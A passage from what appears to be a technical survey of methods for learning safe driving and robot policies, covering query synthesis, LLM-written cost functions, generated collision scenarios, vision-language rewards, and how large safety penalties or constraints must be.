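Here $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the run under the model, $J(\tau)$ measures how useful a label would be, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of $J$. The first is high for runs on which the networks disagree, and the second is high for runs unlike any already labelled. The third is high when the predicted reward is high, which exposes behaviour that is wrongly rewarded. The fourth is high when the predicted reward is low, which produces more examples of danger than ordinary behaviour would.

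The safety test used a flat square with a goal and a trap. During training, the agent started in the corner away from the trap and rarely came near it. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal. Two comparison methods were limited to questions about places the agent had visited, so they learned nothing about the trap, and their agents fell into it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state without the agent having visited any of them, and its agent never fell in.

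The test was easier than it sounds because a program that always gave the correct label stood in for the person. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the movement model by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, so an invented step could put the agent anywhere on the square. They call this experiment a sanity check, designed so that strictly realistic runs should fail. It shows that labels for invented states can replace visits to real ones, but not that a learned model will produce the right states.

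That second problem is harder because the term $\lambda \log p(\tau)$ favours runs that resemble the recordings, and accidents are among the runs that resemble them least. A large $\lambda$ keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, while a small one can produce scenes that make no sense to the person labelling them. In a car racing video game where the learner saw only images, the setting of $\lambda$ that gave the most realistic runs worked best. Of the four kinds of query, those with the lowest predicted reward mattered most in this game, because without them the training data seldom showed the car leaving the road.

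The racing model had learned from random driving, which would be unacceptable in a real car. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that this first step may involve unsafe states. They suggest reusing one model for many tasks, or training it on safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

The labels also don't show how severe a failure is, and the researchers chose the point values themselves. In the square, a good step earned 1 point and an unsafe one lost 10, while in the racing game a good step earned 10 and an unsafe one lost 1.

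### PROCO: turning a description into a cost

ReQueST needs a label for every invented step. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* introduced PROCO in May 2026, a method that needs one written description of the danger and a few real failures. PROCO learns a cost function but takes the task reward as given, so it addresses only the safety half of the problem.

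PROCO is for datasets whose recordings stop just before a failure. The paper's example is a robot whose operators intervene whenever it is about to hit something. Failure may already be unavoidable from the last states in such a recording, but an ordinary offline method treats those states as safe.

PROCO has five steps:

1. A person describes in words what is unsafe and what each number in the robot's observations means. A language model then writes a short program that marks each state as safe or unsafe, with instructions to be a little stricter than the description.
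2. The program has to mark all of 100 real unsafe samples as unsafe, along with 10% to 30% of the safe data. If it fails, the language model gets the percentages as feedback and tries again, up to ten times.
3. Seven neural networks learn from the safe data to predict the next state, and PROCO keeps the best five.
4. Starting from recorded states, PROCO imagines what would happen if the agent followed its current policy with some random noise. It keeps the imagined runs that reach a state marked unsafe.
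5. PROCO uses the recorded and imagined data to estimate which states are doomed. An existing offline method then trains a policy with these estimates.

In one task, a robot has to push a box without coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar. The language model's first program set the thresholds at 0.3 metres for hazards and 0.45 for pillars, which marked only 2% of the safe data as unsafe. After feedback, the model raised them to 0.6 and 0.75 metres, which marked 40%. The final version used 0.45 and 0.6 metres.

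The description already included the 0.3 metres, so the language model only translated a rule into code and added a margin. According to the paper, a human expert could do the same job with more labour.

Testing on real failures revealed an error that the description could not. In a walking task, the robot must stay below a speed of 2.3415, but its observations record only its speed at the end of each step, and it may have moved faster during the step. A program with a 5% margin therefore recognised only 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. With a 10% margin, it recognised 99, and the language model then increased the margin to 15%.

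To find doomed states, PROCO uses the recursion for $V_h^*$, but takes the worst prediction among its networks. If we leave out discounting, the estimate is

$$V_h(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\; \min_a \max_{s' \in \hat{T}(s,a)} V_h(s')\right\},$$

where $\hat{T}(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the networks predict. A state counts as avoidable trouble only if some action looks safe to every network.

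The strict cost function makes this calculation more reliable. Suppose a recording ends with our car travelling at 20 metres per second, 12 metres from the stationary lorry. The car covers about 2 metres every tenth of a second. If only gaps of less than 2 metres count as unsafe, the model has to predict at least five steps ahead to detect the danger, and its errors add up with every step. If the cost function marks every gap below 11 metres as unsafe, one step is enough. The recursion can then mark earlier states in the recording as dangerous too.

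A simple distance rule makes doomed states easier to find because it is strict, but it also forbids some harmless behaviour, such as approaching the lorry at walking pace.

### PROCO's results on 17 tasks

The researchers removed all unsafe data from the datasets for 17 simulated robot tasks, except the 100 samples used to check each cost function. Twelve tasks involve navigating among obstacles, and five involve moving quickly without breaking a speed limit. They added PROCO to three existing offline methods. One of them, FISOR, gives the agent different goals depending on whether it can still stay safe from its current state.

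| Method | Tasks within the safety limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 of 17 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 of 17 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 of 17 | 1.44 | 0.19 |
| Copying the safe data | 0 of 17 | 4.44 | 0.36 |

The last row shows, as ChauffeurNet did, that a policy that copies only safe behaviour can still be unsafe. FISOR did even worse because, without unsafe examples, maximizing reward led it into states that the data didn't cover.

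PROCO makes all three methods much safer, but the safety limit is loose. A cost of 1 in the table means ten unsafe steps in a run, so FISOR with PROCO still averaged about six per run.

The loss of reward is also large. On a scale from 0 for the worst run in the dataset to 1 for the best, FISOR with PROCO scored 0.03 or less in six of the 17 tasks. Some of the safety may therefore come from agents that hardly attempt the task, like the cart-pole policy that lets the pole fall at once. This doesn't explain all of the safety, because the agent scored about 0.5 in two of the speed-limit tasks without any violations.

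The researchers also removed or changed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of PROCO (with FISOR) | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| No instruction to be stricter than the description | 1.51 | 0.17 |
| No checks on the cost function | 1.45 | 0.15 |
| No imagined runs | 1.27 | 0.19 |
| Recorded states keep their original "safe" labels | 1.01 | 0.17 |
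| No random noise in the imagined runs | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Imagined runs also train the policy and reward estimates | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Imagined runs of five steps instead of one | 4.41 | 0.15 |

Even without imagined runs, the average cost was far below FISOR's 10.70. Most of the improvement therefore came from the strict cost function, which only relabelled the recorded data. The imagined runs cut the remaining cost by about half. The checks mattered almost as much as the strictness. However, the experiment removed the checks against safe data and those against unsafe data together, so we can't tell how much the 100 real failures contributed.

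The average cost depended somewhat on the language model. It was 0.60 with OpenAI's o4-mini, 0.61 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.97 with DeepSeek R1.

The researchers then put some of the unsafe data back. With 10% of it, FISOR's average cost was still about 7, while PROCO's was about 0.75. Adding more raised PROCO's cost moderately, probably because its policy partly imitates the data and so copies some unsafe actions. With all the unsafe data, PROCO was still safer than FISOR alone but earned less reward. Descriptions of failures are most valuable when real failures are scarce.

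### Generating collisions for driving

A traffic accident involves several road users whose movements must be consistent with one another, whereas a robot's safety limit may fit in one sentence. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) presents CollisionGen, which turns written descriptions of accidents into simulated traffic. A language model converts each description into a list of vehicles with rough positions, speeds and manoeuvres. A second network then places the vehicles on a real road map and predicts their movements.

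Most of the generated scenes were unusable. Of the 53,510, only 2,268 contained a collision between vehicles that had kept to their lanes. The researchers then simulated a fixed set of manoeuvres in each of these scenes and discarded the 366 in which every manoeuvre ended in a crash. The remaining 1,902, or 3.6% of the original scenes, became the dataset. When the researchers used official crash reports as the descriptions, only 517 scenes were usable.

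A generated collision shows a planner what went wrong but not what the driver should have done, so there is nothing to imitate. Instead of imitating driving, the companion method, SafeFusion, scores a fixed set of trajectories from real driving in a simulator and trains a network to predict the scores. The scores come from a hand-written reward formula in which collision avoidance is a multiplier, so a trajectory that scores zero for causing a crash scores zero overall, however comfortable or fast it is.

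| Training method | Score on collision scenes | Score on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and simulator scores | 0.266 | 0.831 |
| Simulator scores only | 0.336 | 0.833 |
| Simulator scores with collision scenes (SafeFusion) | 0.415 | 0.832 |

Wang and colleagues report a 56% improvement on collision scenes. Nearly half of that gain came from dropping imitation, before the planner had seen any generated collisions. Adding the generated collisions then raised the score from 0.336 to 0.415 without making ordinary driving worse.

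The 200 collision scenes in the test came from the same generator as the training scenes, so the planner may partly have learned patterns specific to that generator. A further test used scenes from real driving logs on which the original planner had failed, and the score rose from 0.264 to 0.400. This is better evidence that the training carries over to real traffic, but the comparison favors SafeFusion, because almost any planner with different weaknesses would do better than the original on scenes selected for the original's failures.

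### Building a collision backwards

CollisionGen discards most of what it generates because two vehicles that start in sensible places usually don't collide. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, start from the crash instead. Their method, COSTER, adds a new car to a recorded traffic scene:

1. A network trained on ordinary traffic estimates where other vehicles are likely to be at each moment, and how fast they would be going.
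2. COSTER picks the moment when the likely speeds around the test car are most varied, since earlier research links mixed speeds to crashes.
3. It puts a new car in the most likely nearby spot, then slides it towards the test car until they touch.
4. A second network, trained to work out where real vehicles came from, traces the new car's path backwards from the crash.

When the scene is played forwards, a car arrives from a plausible place and hits the test car. Kim and Choi could build a collision from 74% of the recorded scenes, compared with about 9% for two methods that redirect a car already in the scene.

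They also tested whether unrealistic accidents do harm. They trained driving agents in a simulator on 1,000 scenes from each method, then tested them on difficult scenes Waymo recorded on real roads.

| Training scenes | Inserted or redirected cars that left the road | Collision rate on difficult scenes | Collision rate on ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered recordings | – | 32% | 17% |
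| CAT | 12.3% | 33% | 18% |
| SEAL | 19.1% | 27% | 16% |
| Adv-BMT | 62.3% | 38% | 20% |
| COSTER | 10.2% | 22% | 15% |

Training on Adv-BMT's accidents made agents worse than training on no accidents. Adv-BMT also works backwards from the collision, but it places the new car at random, and 62% of its cars leave the road. An agent that trains on such scenes may learn to watch for cars coming from off the road. When Kim and Choi gave their own backward model these random placements, 52% of the cars left the road, so most of the problem came from the placement.

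Realism can't be the only factor, though, because SEAL's scenes reduced collisions and CAT's didn't, even though CAT's cars left the road less often. Variety may matter too, and COSTER's collisions were the most varied in point of impact and relative speed.

Even the best agents crashed in 22% of the difficult scenes. COSTER also covers only collisions between vehicles, and Kim and Choi note that it may overlook dangers in traffic where all the cars move at similar speeds. A pile-up in fast, steady motorway traffic could be one such danger.

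### DriveVLM-RL: a vision-language model as the judge

Generated collisions must still be scored. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses vision-language models, which relate images to text, for part of the scoring. It uses them only during training, because they are too slow and make too many mistakes to control a moving car.

One part of the system compares a view of the road from above with two sentences: "the road is clear with no car accidents" and "two cars have collided with each other on the road". If $\text{sim}$ measures how well an image matches a sentence, the score is

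$$R_{\text{static}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{clear road}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{collision}).$$

The other part handles risks that depend on movement. When a detector finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or an animal in the camera image, a larger model uses several recent frames to describe the danger, for example that a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The system then scores how closely the image matches this description. The combined score sets a target speed, so the agent gets the most reward by slowing down when the scene looks dangerous.

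The agent trained in one simulated town and drove ten test routes there. It completed 57% of them, compared with 40% for VLM-RL, the same group's earlier system, which uses only fixed sentences. Its average impact speed was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL. But it collided twice as often, 0.20 times per run compared with 0.10. With the vision-language model, the agent seems to have learned to slow down before an impact more than to avoid one.

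Huang and colleagues also tested whether the models' judgement was enough by itself. During training, they removed the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist and let the run continue after such a collision.

| Without a collision penalty | DriveVLM-RL | VLM-RL | ChatScene (hand-written reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vulnerable road users during training | 476 | 608 | 556 |
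| Recent training runs with such a collision | 27% | 34% | 33% |
| Test routes completed | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| Collisions per test run | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Average impact speed in tests (km/h) | 0.69 | 4.59 | 3.91 |

Removing the penalty hardly changed the number of collisions in the tests, which supports the claim that an agent can learn some caution from a model's assessment of images. However, the agent still hit a pedestrian or cyclist in more than a quarter of its recent training runs. The total of 476 also varied by about 176 between training runs, so the agent's lead over the other methods is uncertain. Crashes with vehicles still penalised the agent, because they ended the run and it lost its future reward.

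The method also doesn't prevent accidents during training. It removes the need to assign a number to each accident, but the agent still had hundreds, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

The agent did poorly in four towns it had never seen, completing an average of 5.8% of the routes, compared with 6.8% for VLM-RL and 14.3% for ChatScene. Its collisions were still the slowest, averaging 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for the other two.

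### Model errors far from the data

A model trained on safe recordings has to predict what happens in situations that those recordings leave out. Suppose all the braking in the data is gentle, and the model estimates that our car can brake at 10 metres per second squared when the true figure is 8. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, it will calculate a stopping distance of 20 metres instead of 25. It will therefore classify every state between 20 and 25 metres from the lorry as safe, although the crash is already unavoidable.

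Using several networks helps PROCO if their errors differ, because one pessimistic prediction is enough to mark a state as unsafe. But networks that learned from the same gentle braking may all be wrong in the same direction. One of PROCO's theorems assumes that the true outcome is always among the predictions, which the paper admits is rarely true in practice.

The five-step imagined runs raised the average cost from 0.60 to 4.41, which shows how much such errors can matter. Nearly all of the increase was in the navigation tasks, where the environment is harder to predict. In the tasks with a speed limit, where the model was more accurate, longer runs caused no such increase.

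PROCO can also be added to other methods at limited risk. The paper proves that, however bad the model is, adding PROCO won't make a recorded state look safe if the original method rated it unsafe. The theorem covers only the estimates of danger, so it doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy is safe.

This kind of error affects ReQueST less when it learns the reward. If the model shows a car skidding into a wall when the real car would have stopped, the person's label for hitting the wall is still correct. The error causes trouble later, when the agent uses the same model to plan.

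All five systems were tested in simulation. SafeFusion and COSTER came closest to real driving because some of their test scenes came from real roads, but the car was still simulated. None of these experiments measures what happens when a real car's brakes, tyres or sensors behave differently from the simulator's.

### Dangers nobody described

People can only describe dangers they have thought of. The detector in DriveVLM-RL triggers a closer look when it finds one of 11 kinds of road user, including elephants, bears and giraffes. Fallen trees and holes in the road aren't on the list. If the detector misses something, the system relies on its two fixed sentences, and neither mentions trees or holes.

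PROCO can't use a written warning about black ice if none of the robot's measurements reveal the ice. It also doesn't work with camera images. According to the paper, vision-language models can't yet write accurate enough cost functions for images, and asking one to judge every image would be too expensive.

A small set of real failures can expose a gap in the description. Suppose 1% of unsafe events are of a kind that the description's writer forgot. A random sample of 100 unsafe events has a 63% chance of including at least one of these, and PROCO's cost function would then probably fail its check. But the language model receives only the percentage of the sample that the function got right, so it may widen the margins around the dangers already in the description. A person would have to look at the event the function missed and add the new danger to the description.

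ReQueST requires less imagination from people, because they only have to recognise a danger when they see it. Its searches for unfamiliar runs could show someone a hazard they would never have thought to write down. But the model must still be able to generate the hazard, and a model trained only on data from dry roads is unlikely to produce a convincing skid on black ice.

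## The view that safety rules should be written and only the rest learned

PROCO's language model only had to turn a rule that a person had already stated into code. If people can state the rules, it is simpler to build them in by hand and learn only what nobody can write down. "Do not hit anything" is easy to write, but a learner can hardly infer how much weight to give it from drivers who never crash. Few engineers could write a formula for comfort or courtesy, but every trip shows how gently people brake and when they let someone merge.

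This plan brings back part of the hand-written reward that IRL was meant to replace, so it risks the errors that Knox and colleagues found in such rewards. Its supporters hope that a short list of safety rules will contain fewer of them.

### Dividing the work

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) proposed an early version of this division. Its learned policy produces "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each nearby car. A hand-written planner then finds the trajectory that best fits these desires. For example, giving way means arriving at least half a second after the other car. The planner may not choose a trajectory that leaves the road or comes close to where another vehicle will be at about the same time.

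Supporters of this view keep safety rules outside the learner to avoid a statistical problem. Suppose ordinary runs score between −1 and 1, and a run with an accident scores $-r$. If accidents have probability $p$, they lower the average score by only $pr$. Unless $r$ is much larger than $1/p$, the learner may prefer reckless driving that completes more overtakes. But making $r$ that large raises the variance of the score to about $pr^2$. With $p = 10^{-9}$ and $r = 10^{10}$, accidents lower the average by 10 points and the variance is $10^{11}$, so estimating the average to within 0.1 would take about ten trillion runs.

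Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried the system on a simulated merge in which cars from both sides have to cross over. They call this a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it relied on proprietary software and data. They did not compare the system with other approaches.

Newer systems often put the rules into the training reward instead. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) starts with a policy that imitates experts, then rewards it for obeying the traffic rules that apply in each scene and penalises it for departing from the expert's controls. The reward has no written term for smoothness or comfort. *DriveDPO* (2025) combines similarity to human trajectories with a rule-based safety score in one training signal.

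### Waymo's simple safety reward

In 2022, Waymo researchers tested the idea on a large amount of real driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They trained a policy to maximise

$$J_R(\pi) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\pi(a_i|s_i).$$

The first term, $J_R(\pi)$, is the policy's expected long-run total of a written reward $R$. The second rewards the policy for giving high probability to the actions $a_i$ that the experts took in the $N$ recorded states $s_i$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The written reward has only two parts. One falls from 0 to −1 as the gap to another vehicle shrinks from one metre to zero. The other starts to fall when the car is within a metre of the road's edge and reaches −2 when the car is a metre past the edge. Neither part depends on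 speed, so a scrape and a violent crash receive the same penalty at the moment of contact.

Lu and colleagues also chose which situations to train on. They had a model that predicted whether one of Waymo's planners would crash or nearly crash in a given segment. The model had learned from 5,600 segments that people had labelled as dangerous and 80,000 that they had labelled as safe. Three of the four methods they compared did best on the hardest segments when trained on the hardest 10%. The fourth, which used only the written reward, did slightly better when trained on the hardest 1%. These are the results for training on the hardest 10%:

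| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Written reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Copying and written reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a segment in which the car hits something or leaves the road. On the hardest 1% of segments, the combination failed 38% less often than the better imitation method and 40% less often than the written reward alone. But across all segments, it failed slightly more often than MGAIL and covered less distance, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. A small extra reward for progress made the car go further without much loss of safety.

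The two-part reward had no term for traffic rules, so the car could learn them only by imitation, and some of its failures reflect this. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of MGAIL. The combined method had fewer small side collisions (8 compared with 16) and left the road less often (2 compared with 8). But it also had 7 collisions after straying into another lane, while MGAIL had none.

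In another 15 cases, a vehicle replaying its recorded movements ran into the car, compared with 6 for MGAIL. Some of these collisions may be artificial because a real driver could have braked.

### TreeIRL: searching for safe trajectories and choosing a human-like one

Motional's TreeIRL separates the written and learned parts more clearly. Tomov and colleagues kept DriveIRL's learned scorer but replaced its fixed menu of trajectories with a search that looks for suitable ones in each situation:

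1. A neural network predicts where the other road users will go over the next eight seconds.
2. The search builds a tree of possible futures for the car. Every half second, the car can change its acceleration in one of five ways, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences.
3. The search makes 400 passes through the tree. Each pass follows a promising branch to a new state, estimates the rest of the run with the Intelligent Driver Model, and updates the branch's value using a hand-written reward.
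4. The search turns 100 of the most-visited branches into complete trajectories.
5. The learned scorer picks the trajectory that looks most like human driving.

The hand-written reward subtracts ten times the square of the difference in speed for each half-second in which the car overlaps the vehicle in front. A car that hits a stationary lorry at 9 metres per second therefore loses 810 points. A car driving 1 metre per second below the speed limit loses 0.1 points per half-second, so it would have to do this for more than an hour to lose as many. The engineers chose these weights, so the severity of a collision did not have to be learned from demonstrations.

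Tomov and colleagues first ran TreeIRL and six other planners on 7,051 simulated scenes from Las Vegas. Five of the seven, including TreeIRL, had collision rates of about 1%. The Intelligent Driver Model had 2% and a pure imitation planner 5%. The team dropped those two, along with a planner trained by reinforcement learning that left the drivable area in 11% of scenes. They then compared the remaining four on 134 simulated scenes in which another vehicle suddenly cut in, and on public roads in Las Vegas with a safety driver:

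| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with safety filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per simulated cut-in | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Comfort score in simulated cut-ins | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Autonomous miles on public roads | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per report of driving too slowly | over 115.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |
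| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

DriveIRL's safety filter prevented slightly more collisions in the cut-ins than TreeIRL did, but it caused abrupt braking. Once the filter had removed the dangerous trajectories from the fixed set, there may have been few comfortable ones left.

On the road, TreeIRL went furthest between safety takeovers and between reports of discomfort. It had two reports of driving too slowly, while the search alone had none in its shorter test. Tomov and colleagues describe TreeIRL's safety as roughly two orders of magnitude better than DriveIRL's. That is true of takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, which DriveIRL needed every 2.6 miles and TreeIRL never did, but the improvement across all safety takeovers was about twelvefold. These figures depend on the safety driver's judgement, and later simulations showed that many of the takeovers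 weren't needed to prevent a collision.

TreeIRL had 15 safety takeovers, including four at traffic lights, even though its reward penalises running a red light. None of the 15 was for a cut-in, but by the rule of three, such takeovers could be needed as often as once every 90 miles.

The learned scorer was meant mainly for comfort, but adding it to the search also cut collisions in the simulated cut-ins from 0.31 to 0.19 and more than doubled the miles per takeover. A trajectory that resembles human driving is probably less likely to be dangerous, so the two parts' roles overlap more than the design suggests.

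The system controls only the car's speed along the centre of its lane, so it can't swerve or change lanes. It also uses a single prediction for each of the other road users and assumes that they won't react to the car.

### A safety term that switches on at a crossing

TreeIRL's reward applies the same terms in every scene. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, 2025) presents a written reward that changes when a collision is possible. The researchers wanted to add rewards to existing recordings so that an offline learner could use those recordings. Their test case is a zebra crossing where a parked van can hide a pedestrian.

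A neural network first labels each pixel of the camera image as road, pedestrian, vehicle and so on. Hand-written rules then add up three risks: a pedestrian on the road, a crossing partly hidden by vehicles, and a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago but has disappeared. If the total is high enough, a switch $c$ changes from 0 to 1. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

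$$R = -c\left(\zeta\frac{v^2}{d} + \eta\,\mathbf{1}[d=0]\right) + (1-c)\,\mu v - \xi(\Delta v)^2.$$

$v$ is the car's speed, $d$ its distance from the pedestrian, and $\Delta v$ its change in speed. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[d=0]$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and the other Greek letters are weights the designer chooses. When the switch is off, the car earns reward for speed. When it is on, the car earns no reward for speed, and doubling its speed quadruples the penalty for approaching the pedestrian.

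Asodia and colleagues labelled 22,101 steps of simulated driving with this reward and trained policies on them with three offline algorithms. In the hardest test, with 50 pedestrians and a van hiding the crossing, the same reward produced very different drivers:

| Algorithm | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| CQL | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| BPPO | 91% | 9% | 0% |

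A written safety term therefore doesn't determine how safe the agent will be. The results also only modestly support the labels from a vision-language model. When half the recorded runs had a reward of zero instead, IQL reached the goal 89% of the time without a collision. The labels did worse, with 77% success and 6% collisions.

The researchers then applied their rules to 1,315 real images from Audi's driving dataset and asked one person to judge the same images. The rules flagged 28.9% of the images that the person considered unsafe and 23.6% of those the person considered safe, so they hardly distinguished between the two groups. They detected a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the person had missed, but failed to detect a clearly visible pedestrian, possibly because the pixels below that pedestrian's feet included road markings as well as road. One annotator is too few to show whether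 the rules or the person was right more often. The researchers did not train a policy on the real images.

### How large must a written penalty be?

An absolute rule needs no number, but a rule inside a reward does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* calculates a penalty that is large enough under simple conditions. The agent loses $C$ points at every step after it enters an unsafe state, and it can never leave. Ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and an agent in a doomed state reaches an unsafe one within $H^*$ steps. Every safe action is then better than every unsafe one if

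$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

A reckless action benefits the agent immediately, while discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty $C$ must exceed about 0.29 if disaster follows within 25 steps (2.5 seconds at ten steps a second). If disaster can take 1,000 steps, $C$ must exceed about 23,000.

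The penalty needed to prevent unsafe behavior also depends on the length of the task. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a small example in which the agent loses 1 point for every step until the run ends. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is also 1 point, the best policy is to go there deliberately and end the run. A penalty of more than 2 points prevents this. Longer tasks can need larger penalties, because ending them early avoids more of the step penalties.

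Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a large enough finite penalty always exists and that, in theory, larger ones do no harm. They warn that in practice a huge penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems, and that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to calculate.

These guarantees assume that each action leads to one definite next state, so an agent that starts in a safe state can avoid all risk. Real drivers face some risk on every trip, so the size of the penalty determines how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one accident. In the detour example, penalties of 201 and 1,000,000 led to different choices on the second road. Someone who writes the penalty by hand still has to decide how much delay to accept, but can use evidence that the demonstrations lack, such as injury records.

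### Rules that conflict and dangers that go unseen

Suppose a lorry has broken down in the car's lane and the only way past is to cross a solid white line. Most drivers would check for oncoming traffic and cross. If the rule about the line is absolute, the car waits behind the lorry indefinitely. If breaking the rule only incurs a penalty, someone has to decide how large that penalty should be relative to those for other rules. The reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* averages the scores for all the rules that apply. If ten rules apply and each score runs from 0 to 1, completely failing any one of them lowers the reward by about a tenth of a point, however serious the consequences.

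*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a learned policy for such deadlocks. A rule-based planner handles routine driving by scoring 15 possible trajectories. The learned policy takes over if all of them score zero because they would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress.

Context is hard to write into rules, even when the rules don't conflict. In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that rule-based rewards need few resources and are easy to interpret, but often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or the car gives way at the right moment.

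A rule also can't protect someone the system fails to detect. A rule against hitting pedestrians may take one line to write, but it relies on a network that has learned what pedestrians look like, and the Audi test shows how a small error in interpreting the image can prevent the rule from being applied. TreeIRL similarly depends on a learned prediction of where other vehicles will go. If the network predicts that a van will stay in its lane, the search can rate a trajectory as safe just before the van cuts in. The safety of these systems therefore still depends partly on learning from data in which the most dangerous situations are rare.

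Written rules suit driving because a collision is easy to define. A robot that helps patients out of bed can obey a limit on how hard it pulls, but a rule for stopping when a patient is frightened is much harder to write. In conversation, a program can block a list of offensive words and still produce a cruel reply from ordinary ones. In such tasks, written rules can cover only a few clear limits, and most of what makes the behaviour safe has to be learned.

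### The case for keeping safety in the learned part

Tomov and colleagues themselves suggest replacing TreeIRL's hand-written reward with one learned from data, though they haven't tested this. The learned reward could also capture human-like driving, so the system might no longer need a separate scorer. But the learned reward would have to evaluate the collisions that the search simulates, and the expert recordings contain no collisions, so the severity gap would return.

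A system can also keep the written rules and learn rewards for the qualities they don't cover. Yang and colleagues describe several driving systems that do this, including one that learns from people's choices between pairs of trajectories.

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) is at the opposite extreme. It uses no human driving and trains a planner entirely on written rewards. The planner scored 72.0 on a driving benchmark when the reward had only safety terms, and 82.4 when it also included progress. But the benchmark calculates its score from the same kinds of rules as the reward, so a high score doesn't show that the planner handles what the rules leave out.

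Waymo's results suggest that demonstrations teach some of what a policy needs to drive safely. Across all segments, the policy that only copied experts had a failure rate of 3.64%, compared with 5.60% for the policy trained only on the written safety reward. In one scene, the reward-only policy slowed down in the middle of an intersection, and the vehicle behind ran into it. A policy trained on both the reward and human demonstrations kept up its speed and got through safely.

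## Whether to learn safety as a penalty or as a separate constraint

An engineer can learn some safety requirements from demonstrations either as a penalty in the reward or as a separate cost function with its own limit. The two approaches are similar because the usual way to solve a constrained problem is to turn the constraint into a penalty. Some researchers therefore argue that ordinary IRL can achieve the same results as ICRL with a simpler method. Others reply that a penalty learned in one task may be too small for the next.

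Suppose a shortcut across forbidden ground gains the agent 3 points, and a learner infers a penalty of 5 from demonstrations in which experts avoid it. The agent would lose 2 points overall by taking the shortcut, so it doesn't. If the same shortcut gains 8 points in a new task, the agent comes out 3 points ahead and takes it. A constraint would forbid the shortcut however much it gained.

The learner made no mistake in the first task. As with the detour, the experts' choice gave only a lower bound on the penalty, here 3 points.

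### How a constraint turns into a penalty

Let $J(\pi, r)$ be the expected long-run total of $r$ under a policy $\pi$. An agent that maximises $J(\pi, r)$ while keeping $J(\pi, c)$ at or below a limit $\epsilon$ can solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; J(\pi, r) - \lambda\,\bigl(J(\pi, c) - \epsilon\bigr).$$

The number $\lambda$, known as a Lagrange multiplier, is a price for each unit of cost. Training adjusts it with the rule

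$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J(\pi,c) - \epsilon)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

In the new task above, suppose the shortcut has a cost of 5 and the limit is zero. We start with $\lambda = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The shortcut is worth $8 - 5 = 3$, so the agent takes it, and $\lambda$ rises to 1.5. The shortcut is then worth $8 - 7.5 = 0.5$, so the agent takes it again, and $\lambda$ rises to 2. Now the shortcut is worth $8 - 10 = -2$, so the agent avoids it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that a fixed penalty is the same calculation with $\eta = 0$. In that case $\lambda$ stays at 1 and the agent keeps taking the shortcut.

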